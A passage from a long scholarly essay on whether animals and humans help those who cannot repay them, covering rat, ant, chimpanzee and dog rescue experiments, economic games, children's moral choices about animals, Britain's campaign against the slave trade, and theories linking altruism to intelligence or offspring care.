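Trapped rats gave about as many alarm calls in front of rats that knew their strain as in front of rats that didn't, yet most of the rats unfamiliar with the strain didn't free them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distress alone moves rats to help. The perception–action model allows for the difference because it predicts stronger empathy for familiar individuals. A simpler explanation is that the rats that didn't help may not have wanted the trapped rat's company. Rats that didn't learn to open the door spent less time near the closed restrainer and fought more with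 the other rat once it was out.

### Empathy or company?

In 2011, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule out company as a motive. They took nine rats that had already learned to free a cagemate and changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena. The free rats kept opening the door for about a month, even though they could no longer meet the rat they had freed. They gradually stopped when the restrainer was empty.

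All nine had first learned to open the door when doing so brought them company. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and his colleagues therefore reversed the order of the conditions. *Observation of rescue behaviour in wild boar (Sus scrofa)* (Masilkova, Ježek and colleagues, 2021) reports that rats that began with the separate chamber did not learn to open the door. Silberberg's group also found that trapped rats often went back into the tube, and that experienced free rats kept touching the door when this no longer released anyone. They propose that a trapped rat first leaves the tube because it is afraid of an unfamiliar place, and that once this fear fades, both rats mainly want to be together.

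Habit alone cannot explain the results of the 2011 experiment, because the same rats stopped opening the restrainer when it was empty. Four of them had the empty restrainer first, stopped opening it, and began again when a cagemate was inside. So the trapped rat made a difference, but perhaps only by attracting the free rat to the restrainer, where it opened the door as it had learned to do.

If rats don't mind the restrainer, there is no distress to relieve, and Masilkova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which rats seemed to find being in the tube rewarding. In the 2011 experiment, though, the trapped rats did give alarm calls. Among male pairs, 20% to 27% of the recordings from the first three days contained alarm calls, compared with about 15% over all 12 days. On the first day, every call the experimenters could trace came from the trapped rat. The calls were most common before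 most rats had learned to open the door, which suggests that the later, faster openings were not mainly a response to alarm.

Soaking a rat is a more reliable way to make it uncomfortable. In an experiment that Nobuya Sato and colleagues published in 2015, rats opened a door for a cagemate standing in water but not for a dry one. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues confirmed that rats would rather release a wet rat than a dry one. But after five more experiments, they attributed this preference to two rewards for the free rat: contact with the released rat and being near the pool, which rats apparently like. Without those experiments, the preference would have looked like strong evidence of concern.

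Later experiments have not settled the dispute. Newen cites a 2021 study in which rats stopped helping when helping brought them no contact, and a 2020 study in which they helped even without contact. Mice may be interested in the restraint tool itself, which is how *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*, a 2019 study, explains their behaviour.

Researchers have also used drugs to test whether the helper's own feelings matter. Rats given midazolam, which reduces anxiety, mostly failed to free a trapped cagemate but still opened a restrainer to get chocolate. They could evidently still work the door, so the drug seems to have removed a reason for freeing the cagemate. The perception–action model predicts this result if shared distress drives the help. But anxious animals may also want company more than calm ones do, in which case the drug would weaken that desire too.

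Rats probably help partly because they want company. This explains the strain results and why inexperienced rats did not learn when they got no contact. It explains less well why some rats keep helping without contact. The experiments give good evidence that rats care in some sense what happens to a familiar companion, but little evidence that they want to improve its welfare for its own sake.

### Ants that bite the snare

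Ants can carry out precise rescues, although few biologists attribute empathy to them. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) tied a victim to filter paper with nylon thread, partly buried it in sand and watched five ants from one colony for seven minutes. The victim was an active nestmate, a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving, an ant from another colony, an ant of another species or a cricket larva. They also tested an empty snare, and ran each of the six conditions nine times.

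The ants tried to rescue their nestmate in all nine tests with an active nestmate and in none of the other 45. They dug away the sand around her, carried it off and pulled at her legs, but never at her delicate antennae. Once they exposed the thread, they bit it. They ignored the empty snare and the chilled nestmate, and attacked the outsiders.

The ants meet the four standard criteria for rescue at least as well as the rats do. They even work on the object that holds the victim, which is more precise than knocking over a door, as the rats do. If precision were enough to show empathy, ants would have it too. Nowbahari and colleagues think a chemical call for help could by itself explain the digging and pulling, but can hardly explain how ants find and bite the thread. The biting suggests that ants are somewhat sensitive to what is holding the victim, which is different from being sensitive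 to how she feels.

Rats may still have empathy, because two species can do similar things for different reasons. To show that a rat is trying to make another rat feel better, an experimenter would have to change what the action achieves and see whether the rat adjusts. A rat with that goal should stop pressing a door that no longer frees anyone, and it should lose interest in the door if the other rat is happy where it is. The experienced rats that kept touching a useless door did badly on the first test.

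*O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (Miler and Turza, 2021) describes how simple signals can trigger rescue in ants. Buried leaf-cutting ants make a scraping sound that brings nestmates to dig, and in a species of fire ant, carbon dioxide from the victim's body has a similar effect. The rescuers often fail. When experimenters dropped ants into the pits of antlions, insect larvae that trap and eat ants, other ants freed them in only 4 of 58 trials.

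Ants sometimes also rescue members of other species. According to Miler and Turza, *Cataglyphis* ants frequently freed ants that had only just become adults, including those from other colonies and other species, probably because such young ants don't yet carry the scent by which ants recognise outsiders. The rescuers attack older outsiders, which do carry it. This is unusually clear evidence of spillover from the care of nestmates, since the rescuers could not tell another species' young from their own.

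Mice will help a companion that makes no call. Wenjian Sun and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that mice given an unconscious companion first sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. This helped open its airway, and it recovered sooner. They did this more for familiar mice and stopped when the companion began to move. An anaesthetised mouse shows no fear or pain, so contagion of the victim's current feelings cannot explain the response. The observer may instead have become alarmed because its companion didn't react. Unlike these mice, the ants ignored nestmates that didn't move.

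### Help for another species

Most experiments on help across species have tested whether animals help humans. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (2007), Felix Warneken and colleagues tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. A person the chimpanzees didn't know reached unsuccessfully for a stick that they could get. The chimpanzees handed it over more often when the person was reaching for it than when the person was not. Offering them food in return made no difference, and many still helped when they had to climb to fetch the stick. In a further experiment, chimpanzees released a door so that another chimpanzee could get to food.

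The help in these experiments clearly extended beyond kin, and in the first two it extended to another species. But people fed and looked after these chimpanzees every day. Although a stranger had never given them anything, strangers were human like the people who fed them, and giving people what they reach for may have been a habit that had often been rewarded.

Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, call behaviour prosocial only if it benefits another, the actor intends that benefit, and the actor could have done otherwise. A humpback that attacked killer whales purely out of hostility would not meet the second condition, even if a seal escaped as a result. Kopp and colleagues say that experimenters often need control conditions to rule out accidental benefits, for example by removing the one who would benefit or by checking whether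 the situation simply draws attention to an object, as a reaching hand does to a stick.

Claudio Tennie, Keith Jensen and Josep Call tested for accidental help in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016). One group of chimpanzees could release a box so that a partner got food. For another group, the same action kept the partner from getting it. The chimpanzees worked the apparatus whether doing so helped or blocked the partner. If the experiment had included only the first group, every release would have looked like generosity. Tennie and colleagues attribute such help to the design of the task. Their result is strong evidence against interpreting a chimpanzee's operation of a device as kindness, as in the experiment with the door. It is weaker evidence about the experiment with the stick, because there the chimpanzees did respond to whether the person was reaching.

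Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, explain how training can make results misleading in a common test where an animal chooses between food for itself alone and food for itself and a partner. An animal with too little training may not know that one option feeds its partner, while one with too much may choose that option from habit. In a version that used tokens in place of levers, chimpanzees were least generous to partners that begged. If they were responding to need, one would expect begging to make them more generous.

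Dogs have a closer bond with the people they help. For *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners*, Van Bourg and colleagues (2020) shut owners in a large box with a light door that a dog could move aside. When the owners called out in distress, 20 of 60 dogs let them out. Only 19 dogs opened the box when it contained food, which most dogs presumably wanted, so many of the others probably didn't know how to open it. Of the 19 that could get the food, 16 also freed their distressed owner.

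When the owner instead sat in the box and calmly read aloud, 16 of the 60 dogs opened it, four fewer than when the owner was in distress. A wish to be with the owner can therefore explain most of the help, just as in the rats. The dogs seemed more upset when their owner was in distress, and many whined. This suggests that they caught some of the owner's emotion, but a difference of four dogs is too small to show that the emotion made them more likely to help.

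Van Bourg and colleagues suggest that dogs have a strong tendency to rescue compared with rats, about 17% of which freed their cagemate within the first hour in the 2011 experiment. But dogs that have spent years pushing doors open with their noses have an advantage over rats that have never seen a restrainer. Van Bourg and colleagues say that a fair comparison would require first teaching the dogs to open the box.

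Signs of distress in a helper are hard to interpret. Masilkova and colleagues report that a camera in a Czech forest photographed a wild boar sow moving the logs that held shut a cage trap with two young boars inside. Her bristles stood on end in more than half of the pictures of her. She may have caught the young boars' fear, but boars also raise their bristles when they threaten an enemy. The group left without eating the corn that remained in the trap, so she was probably not trying to get food. She may well have been the mother of the trapped boars.

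### Building a power gap into an experiment

A free rat has complete power over a trapped one while the door is shut. The trapped rat cannot force the free rat to help, and a stranger that the free rat will never meet again cannot repay it. Rats still freed strangers of a familiar strain, so they don't need to expect anything in return from the particular rat they free. But the gap in power disappears when the door opens, because the two rats are about the same size. Any stranger of a familiar strain could also have been a cagemate, so a tendency to help group members, who usually can repay, would extend to such strangers.

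In the experiments with chimpanzees and dogs, the human who needs help has more power than the animal. Humans feed these animals and decide where they live, and a trapped owner can reward the dog the same evening. Neither experiment resembles a whale helping a seal, because the whale has no reason to want the seal's goodwill.

The helpers also gave up very little. A rat in a bare arena has little else to do but work at a door, whereas a humpback that stays an hour at an attack loses an hour of feeding. The rats that ended up with less chocolate came closest to a sacrifice, and they weren't hungry. Blystad and colleagues suggest making hungry rats choose between food and a trapped cagemate, so that helping would at least mean giving up something they need.

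An experiment with a large difference in strength would need a strong animal and a much weaker one of another species. Rats and mice would be convenient, but many rats kill mice, so the experimenter would have to keep the mouse behind a barrier. Some of the rats would grow up beside mice, and others would never have met one. The mouse would be in distress in some trials and calm in others. The rat could open a door that always let the mouse escape to a place the rat couldn't reach, but it would lose some of its food by doing so. If helping extends from the animals a rat grew up with to others of their kind, the rats raised beside mice should help more. If rats only want company, they should stop opening the door once they learn that the mouse always leaves. If they are concerned for the mouse, they should open the door when it is in distress and leave it shut when the mouse is calm.

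## How humans treat those who cannot repay them

In experiments with people, researchers can change how much power the weaker party has while keeping everything else the same. Most such experiments use two money-dividing games, which researchers now also give to language models. In the ultimatum game, one player, the allocator, proposes how to split a sum, say $10. The recipient can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither player gets anything. In the dictator game, the recipient has no say and gets whatever the allocator chooses to give. The players are usually strangers who play once and never learn each other's names, so the recipient can't return a favour later.

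An allocator who wanted only money would give nothing in the dictator game, but most people give something. In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About a third gave nothing, and one in six gave half. Offers usually average around 40% in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject them. So people offer more when the recipient can refuse, but fear of rejection can't be the only reason they share.

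### A little power can be worse than none

Between these two games lies a range of others in which the recipient has some power, but less than a full veto. Suppose the allocator offers *x* of the $10. In a common variant, rejecting the offer multiplies both shares by a fraction *δ* instead of destroying them. By rejecting, the recipient loses (1 − *δ*)*x* and makes the allocator lose (1 − *δ*)(10 − *x*). For an offer of $2, the amounts are:

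| *δ* | Recipient loses by rejecting | Allocator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ultimatum game) | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.9 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 1 (dictator game) | nothing | nothing |

As *δ* rises, a selfish allocator has less to fear from an angry recipient, so its offers should fall and be lowest when *δ* reaches 1.

In *Less power or powerless* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues found that allocators lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but raised them again when the recipient had no power at all. The researchers attribute this rise to a change in how allocators saw the situation, because a powerless recipient made them feel socially responsible. Presumably a recipient with a little power still looked like an opponent in a negotiation. Recipients, however, preferred a little power to none and expected to do better with it.

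Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt had found something similar in *Strategy and Fairness in Social Decision Making* (2000). They had people divide chips that were worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient. With 90 chips, an equal split of the money means giving away 60. If the recipient doesn't know what the chips are worth to the allocator, an offer of 45 looks fair and leaves the allocator with twice as much money. Allocators in the ultimatum game exploited this ignorance by offering fewer chips. In the dictator game, what the recipient knew made little difference. Some of the fairness in the ultimatum game was evidently a tactic, which allocators dropped in the dictator game, where they had no use for it, without becoming less fair.

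Hidden self-interest doesn't easily explain these results, since an allocator has even less to fear from a powerless recipient than from a nearly powerless one. The results are consistent with both a caregiving instinct triggered by helplessness and a learned rule against taking advantage of the helpless, and the experiments can't separate the two.

The games may also make people look kinder than they are. If dictators can only give or not give, they have a fairly strong hint about the experiment's purpose. John List tested this in 2007 by letting some dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Far fewer of them gave anything, and many took. The recipients were as powerless as before, so powerlessness alone doesn't guarantee generosity. It also depends a good deal on whether the strong party sees the situation as an occasion for giving.

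### Feeling powerful

Handgraaf and colleagues varied how weak the recipient was. Other psychologists have studied how powerful the potential helper feels, and their results point in the opposite direction.

For *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had people tell each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. The experimenters measured this sense of power rather than assigning it, so perhaps being less easily moved leads people to feel more powerful.

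In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues assigned power experimentally, putting some people in a powerful frame of mind and others in a powerless one, then asked everyone to draw a letter E on their own forehead. Those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. In further experiments, powerful participants were worse at allowing for what other people didn't know, and worse than a control group at reading emotions from people's expressions. But when the replication project Many Labs 3 repeated one of these experiments with a much larger sample in 2016, it found almost no effect. The forehead task is also, at best, a very indirect measure of compassion.

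Samuel Bendahan and colleagues measured exploitation more directly in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). They made some people leaders who decided everyone's pay, including their own. Leaders could increase their own earnings by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. Leaders with more followers did this more, and so did leaders with more options. A leader with many followers can gain more by taking a little from each, so greater temptation may partly explain the effect of having more followers.

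Lois and Riedl (2022), in *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, distinguish the power to decide from the power that comes from having a good alternative if the deal falls through. A humpback has both kinds of power over a seal, while the dictator in a laboratory dictator game has only the power to decide, for about ten minutes and over a few dollars.

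The findings are compatible if noticing a victim and feeling responsible for one are separate steps. An allocator in the dictator game can't overlook the recipient, because the whole task is deciding what that person gets. Outside the laboratory, the strong have to notice the weak before they can feel responsible for them, and feeling powerful may make them less likely to notice. The games don't test this explanation directly, but an experimenter could test it by giving allocators something else to attend to.

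### Children, dogs and pigs

Rachna Reddy and colleagues tested whether toddlers would help a friendly dog get a toy or treat that it could see but not reach. A dog in that position is a fair approximation of a powerless recipient, at least if it belongs to someone else. According to The Jerusalem Post, 97 toddlers took part at a child laboratory in Michigan between 2015 and 2020. They handed over the item 50% of the time when the dog wanted it and 26% of the time when the dog ignored it.

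In *Do children help dogs spontaneously* (2023), Reddy and colleagues report that toddlers gave dogs items more often when the dogs showed interest in them than when the dogs ignored them. They take this difference as evidence that the children were sensitive to the dogs' goals, since the dogs' interest would have made no difference if the toddlers merely liked giving things to dogs. The University of Michigan notes that the children had never met the dogs, and they had almost no prospect of a returned favour.

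One caution is that children were also more likely to hand things over to livelier dogs, and a dog that paws and whines draws attention to the object as well as showing that it wants it. Another is that the children gave up nothing, since the treat wasn't theirs and they had no use for it. Children who lived with a pet dog helped more, perhaps because they understood dogs better or were already in the habit of feeding one.

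Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked instead what children would give up. They told 207 American children aged five to nine that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. One boat held humans and the other dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100, and a child who found the choice too hard could say so. A separate group of 222 adults answered the same questions online. With one passenger in each boat, they chose as follows:

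| | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, human or dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, human or dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, human or pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, human or pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the human. (The phrase "almost all" adults in the paper's summary overstates that result.) The pattern held when the researchers left out children who had saved ten plates over a person, so the children weren't just choosing the bigger number. In a second experiment, the researchers asked what a man who always does the right thing would do. The answers followed the same pattern, so the children weren't only expressing a fondness for dogs. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) later found the same difference between children and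 adults in Poland, with dogs and chimpanzees.

Children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different views of animal minds don't explain the gap. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn the strong preference for humans from society, probably in adolescence, since it did not grow between the ages of five and nine. Young children in cities mostly meet animals as pets and cartoon characters, such as Peppa Pig, whom Caviola and colleagues mention in *Becoming speciesist* (2025). A child who loves Peppa may not know that bacon comes from pigs.

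That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, because it didn't follow any children into adolescence. Adults might also save the human because they think of the family that would be left behind, which has nothing to do with intelligence or the capacity to feel. The children were also mostly white, urban and English-speaking, and they were answering questions about imaginary boats.

Children's concern for pets may spill over to other species. Children who spent time with dogs valued dogs slightly above humans on the researchers' overall score, while other children put humans first. In the first experiment, children who knew dogs also valued pigs more. Laboratory rats similarly freed strangers of a strain they had lived with, but the children's concern seems to reach a different species. However, experimenters assigned the rats' cagemates but not the children's dogs, so the difference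 may arise because families that keep dogs are fonder of animals to begin with. The effect on pigs also did not appear in the smaller second experiment.

### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Laboratory experiments involve small stakes, so political scientists have turned to Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade for evidence of what people will do for the powerless at great expense. In 1805, British ships carried about half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, freed the slaves in British colonies in the 1830s, and spent decades pressing other countries to stop the trade, which ended in 1867.

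Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive moral effort in modern international history. They define such an effort strictly. A state must justify it on moral grounds, it must leave the state's citizens worse off on balance, and its strongest supporters must bear some of the loss themselves. By their estimate, the campaign killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and reduced national income by nearly 2% a year for sixty years. They break the loss down as follows:

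| Source of the loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade and supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

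Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78%, but these rows add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so they may have counted those exports in another row.

A larger problem is that most of the 2% total is income Britain would have earned by carrying on, not money it spent. It spent 0.14% of its income, counting the patrols and the money it paid to slave owners. The historian Alan Lester points out that only the first row concerns the navy's patrols, although campaigners for a memorial to the sailors have claimed the whole 2% for them. Kaufmann and Pape put untied development aid from rich countries between 1975 and 1996 at 0.23% of national income, more than four times the share Britain spent on suppression alone.

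The profits Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade should count for little in the total if the question is how generous it was, because ceasing to harm people is not a gift to them. But they matter a great deal if the question is how much a powerful party will sacrifice once it decides that its treatment of the weak is wrong. Many states would not have given up slave-trading business worth half a per cent of national income for any reason.

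The enslaved could not repay Britain, but they had some power. They revolted in Jamaica in 1831, and the planters' militias killed hundreds of them and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. These reprisals disgusted much of the British public and helped the cause of emancipation. The power gap between Britain and the enslaved was therefore very large, but smaller than the one between a whale and a seal.

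### Conscience, interest and God's anger

At the time, French and American critics suspected that Britain was using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. Kaufmann and Pape consider this and several other selfish explanations, and reject them all:

- The campaign might have opened up other trade with Africa. Some supporters predicted this, but it didn't happen.
- It gave Britain naval bases in West Africa, but these were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had almost no use except against slavers.
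- It might have hurt rival sugar producers by denying them slaves. But by the late 1830s the main effect would have been to make sugar dearer in Britain, which only the planters wanted, and they had lost their influence.
- The British might not have realised what they were giving up. Yet opponents of abolition told them constantly, and 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the trade in 1789 while saying that they expected to lose business by it.

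They also dismiss the historian Eric Williams's theory that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so that Britain lost little by abolition. Sugar production reached a record in 1805. In the 35 years after abolition, it fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in the competing slave economies.

Kaufmann and Pape rule out profit as Britain's motive for acting against slavery, but they do not conclude that the British acted from love of humanity. Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet they did nothing about it for decades. Those who finally acted were mainly Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption of English society that included the aristocracy and the established Church, and they believed that God punishes nations. In 1807 the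 abolitionist James Stephen told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the reason England was suffering. Many Dissenters knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them.

The Dissenters were never close to a majority, so their zeal doesn't explain how they won. Kaufmann and Pape propose that they won through a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists agreed among themselves on little besides slavery and had no other votes to trade, but a party that supported them gained respectability and, later, seats. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the two main parties ranged from 4% to 16% from 1835 to 1857, so governments found it safer to give in.

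Lester reads this as showing that abolition was mostly self-interest, which fits the ministers but leaves out the voters. Politicians gained from winning over the Dissenters only because the Dissenters cared enough about slavery to change their votes. Fear of divine punishment is a less straightforward motive. Someone who opposes slavery only to escape God's anger isn't altruistic in the psychological sense. But the Dissenters thought God was angry because slavery was unjust to the slaves, so it's hard to see how they could have had the fear without the moral judgment. Kaufmann and Pape are probably right that the judgment alone was not enough.

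Figueroa and Fouka (2023) collected some 12,000 anti-slavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 for *Structural Transformation and Value Change* and found that industrialising parishes sent more of them. In Parliament, industrialists were more likely to vote against the interests of slave owners. They had little to lose, since only one manufacturer in the Commons had links to plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests.

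But having little to lose doesn't fully explain support for abolition. Titled members were, if anything, less favourable to it, though only 7% of them had links to slave ownership. Figueroa and Fouka find a difference in values between industrialists and aristocrats. In their speeches, industrialists used more words about harm and fairness than aristocrats did, even in debates that had nothing to do with slavery. The word lists come from modern psychology, so they are a rough guide to what a member of Parliament believed in 1833. Still, it is plausible that the people who led the campaign both disapproved of slavery and made their money elsewhere.

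Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of Britain's anti-slavery patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit, and critics in Parliament tried to end them. Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main influence on how members voted. Their finding agrees with Kaufmann and Pape's view that profit wasn't the motive, but gives more weight to principle and less to electoral calculation.

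It is unclear how much good the patrols did. At their height, around 1850, they took up about 14% of the fleet. Over the whole campaign, they captured about 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them. Lester emphasises that British officials put many of these people into long apprenticeships or the armed forces instead of simply freeing them. Slavers still shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Gwee and Tan think the patrols reduced the trade only modestly and that the decisive event was Brazil's own ban in 1850, which British pressure helped to bring about. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade, largely through that same pressure, which by 1850 included burning slave ships in Brazilian harbours.

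British shoppers helped fund the slave trade while their navy was trying to suppress it. Until 1846, import duties kept most foreign sugar out of Britain and added more than £5 million a year to what Britons paid for sugar. Parliament then equalised the duties, which made slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba cheaper in Britain. Planters there wanted more slaves, and by the late 1840s traders were exporting more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s. Four years after opening the market, Britain refused to withdraw its naval squadron. Both decisions had real support, and many Britons must have approved of both.

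### Rescue and slaughter in numbers

People also help animals, which can neither petition nor revolt, and they do so on a far larger scale. Shelters in the United States took in about 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2024 and found homes for about 4.2 million, according to the database Shelter Animals Count. The annual report *Giving USA* estimates that Americans gave around $21 billion to environmental and animal charities in 2023. *Financing Nature* (2020), a report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University's Atkinson Center, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019. That is about 0.15% of the world's income, close to the share of its national income that Britain spent directly on ending slavery and the slave trade.

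Farming and fishing operate on another scale:

| Animals people kill for food or catch | Number per year |
|---|---|
| Land animals (UN Food and Agriculture Organization) | more than 80 billion |
| Farmed fish (Mood and colleagues, for 2019) | 78 to 171 billion |
| Wild-caught fish (Mood and Brooke, average for 2000 to 2019) | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion |

About nine in ten of the land animals are chickens. The fish figures are estimates because governments record catches by weight, which researchers divide by the likely weight of each fish. Even at the low end, people catch well over 100 wild fish a year for every human alive.

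The comparison is less extreme in money, but the ranking is the same. American farmers received around $250 billion for animals and animal products in 2023, roughly twelve times what Americans gave to environmental and animal charities. *Financing Nature* also estimates that governments spend $274 billion to $542 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage wildlife, at least twice the total spending on conservation from all sources.

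These figures need careful reading, though no reasonable adjustment would reverse the comparison. Death counts don't measure suffering, and a hen on a good farm may have a better life than a wild bird. Scientists still argue about what fish feel, and a wild fish that escapes the net will usually die in some other unpleasant way. The comparison may also overstate how much humans spend on animals for the animals' sake, since people protect forests and wetlands partly for clean water, tourism and flood control.

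People treat pigs and dogs differently, although neither can repay or punish a human stranger. Wilks and colleagues chose them for the sinking boats because they are similar in size, behaviour and intelligence. American slaughterhouses kill more than 20 pigs for every dog or cat that an American shelter takes in. The main difference is that people want to eat pigs, since the power gap is the same in both cases and the animals have roughly the same capacity to suffer.

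Many people do care about pigs. In 2018, about 63% of voters in California supported Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork, eggs and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. Most of those voters presumably ate meat, and they voted to make it more expensive, but very few of them would have voted to ban meat.

A little arithmetic shows how one disposition can produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose an agent counts each unit of harm to a weaker creature as *w* units of loss to itself. It will pay *c* to spare the creature a harm *h* whenever

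*wh* > *c*

and it will inflict the same harm for a gain *g* whenever

*g* > *wh*

Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *h* is 200, so *wh* is 2. The agent will then give up 1 to rescue the creature, but will also harm it for a gain of 3. This is neither hypocritical nor cruel, because the agent cares about the creature equally in both cases and only its own potential gain or loss differs.

The total harm then depends on how often each situation comes up. Chances to save a creature in trouble easily are fairly rare, but profitable uses for animals recur every day, and industry can multiply them by billions. So an agent can care about the weak and still harm them far more than it helps them, if its other aims require it. A record of rescues shows that *w* is above zero, but it is little evidence of what will happen when the weak are in the way or useful. This is why people who forecast how a powerful AI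 would treat humans can cite the human record on either side.

The model leaves out at least two things. Many people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and for them *w* should be larger in the second inequality, which would protect the weak somewhat. But *w* may also shrink when caring about the weak becomes inconvenient. In 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues reported that people attribute less of a mind to animals they think of as food. Hume's colonisers seem to have done something similar when they exaggerated the distance between themselves and the people whose land they wanted. If wanting something from the weak makes the strong care less about them, then the kindness people show when they have nothing to gain is a poor guide to how they will behave when they have something to gain.

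## Whether intelligence or care of the young predicts helping

People give some weight to the interests of creatures that can do nothing for them, though often not much. If that concern is a by-product of intelligence, more intelligent animals should be kinder. If it is a by-product of caring for the young, the animals that provide the most of that care should be the most helpful.

### From foresight to morality

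Ayala (2010), in *The Difference of Being Human*, gives a biologist's version of the by-product argument. He thinks a creature can behave ethically once it can foresee the consequences of its actions, judge some outcomes to be better than others, and choose what to do. All three abilities depend on advanced intelligence, which natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors make and use tools. To see a stone as a knife, for example, one must picture a future in which it cuts something. On this view, morality is an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, as feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

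Ayala doubts that selection favoured morality directly, because judging an act to be wrong does not by itself give anyone more children. He also thinks moral codes vary too much between societies, and change too fast, to be determined by genes. He compares the start of morality to water that heats gradually and then suddenly boils, and he denies that any other living species has even a rudimentary form of it.

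But his three conditions don't include caring about anyone. In Ayala's own example, a man foresees that pulling the trigger will kill his enemy, would prefer his enemy dead, and could choose not to shoot. He meets all three conditions. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking account "in a sympathetic way" of how one's actions affect others, but the three conditions don't supply that sympathy. On empathy, he says that intelligence lets us understand how others are harmed, and that we may then choose to act altruistically "or not". His argument explains why humans can be held responsible for what they do, whether good or bad.

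Ayala cites Darwin in support, but Darwin was more careful. He thought that any animal "endowed with well-marked social instincts" would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. He took the social instincts as given and thought the resulting conscience would depend on them. He wrote that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

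The philosopher Peter Singer gives reason a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans, like other social animals, evolved to care about their relatives and some members of their group.
2. In a group that can reason, people have to defend their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they must appeal to considerations that anyone could accept.
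3. From such an impartial standpoint, my interests matter no more than those of anyone else in the group.
4. My group is also only one among many, so its interests matter no more than those of outsiders, including any animal that can suffer.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps onto it can't know in advance where it will lead.

The third and fourth steps follow from an impartial standpoint, but people will act on them only if they want to be impartial. Part of Singer's answer is that people dislike being inconsistent. This dislike probably moves some people, but a person can also become consistent by no longer claiming to be impartial.

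Singer's second step also has trouble explaining concern for those with much less power. People have to justify themselves to those who can object, and Hume's powerless creatures could not make anyone listen. Singer could reply that people learn to reason impartially among equals and then can't easily stop. This is plausible, but it makes impartial reasoning a kind of spillover too. And because his first step assumes that people already care about somebody, Singer, like Ayala, doesn't derive concern from intelligence alone.

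### The pull of the helpless

Stephanie Preston, who helped develop the perception–action model of empathy, argues in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013) that the human urge to rescue derives from the behaviour of mammal mothers that fetch stray young back to the nest. A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups at first. The hormones of late pregnancy, or several days with pups, suppress this avoidance, and she then starts to retrieve them. The urge to retrieve can be very strong. In a 1969 experiment by W. E. Wilsoncroft, mother rats could press a bar to make a pup slide into the cage, and one fetched several hundred pups.

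Preston thinks that much the same brain systems draw people towards a stranger in danger, and that the older tendency to avoid explains why bystanders sometimes freeze. Her account predicts that the urge to help will be strongest when the victim is young or seems so, is helpless and visibly distressed, and needs something at once that the observer knows how to provide. A toddler on a railway line meets all these conditions, while a distant population facing a slow famine meets few. The account also predicts that a strong swimmer will dive in after a drowning child more readily than a poor swimmer who feels just as sorry for the child.

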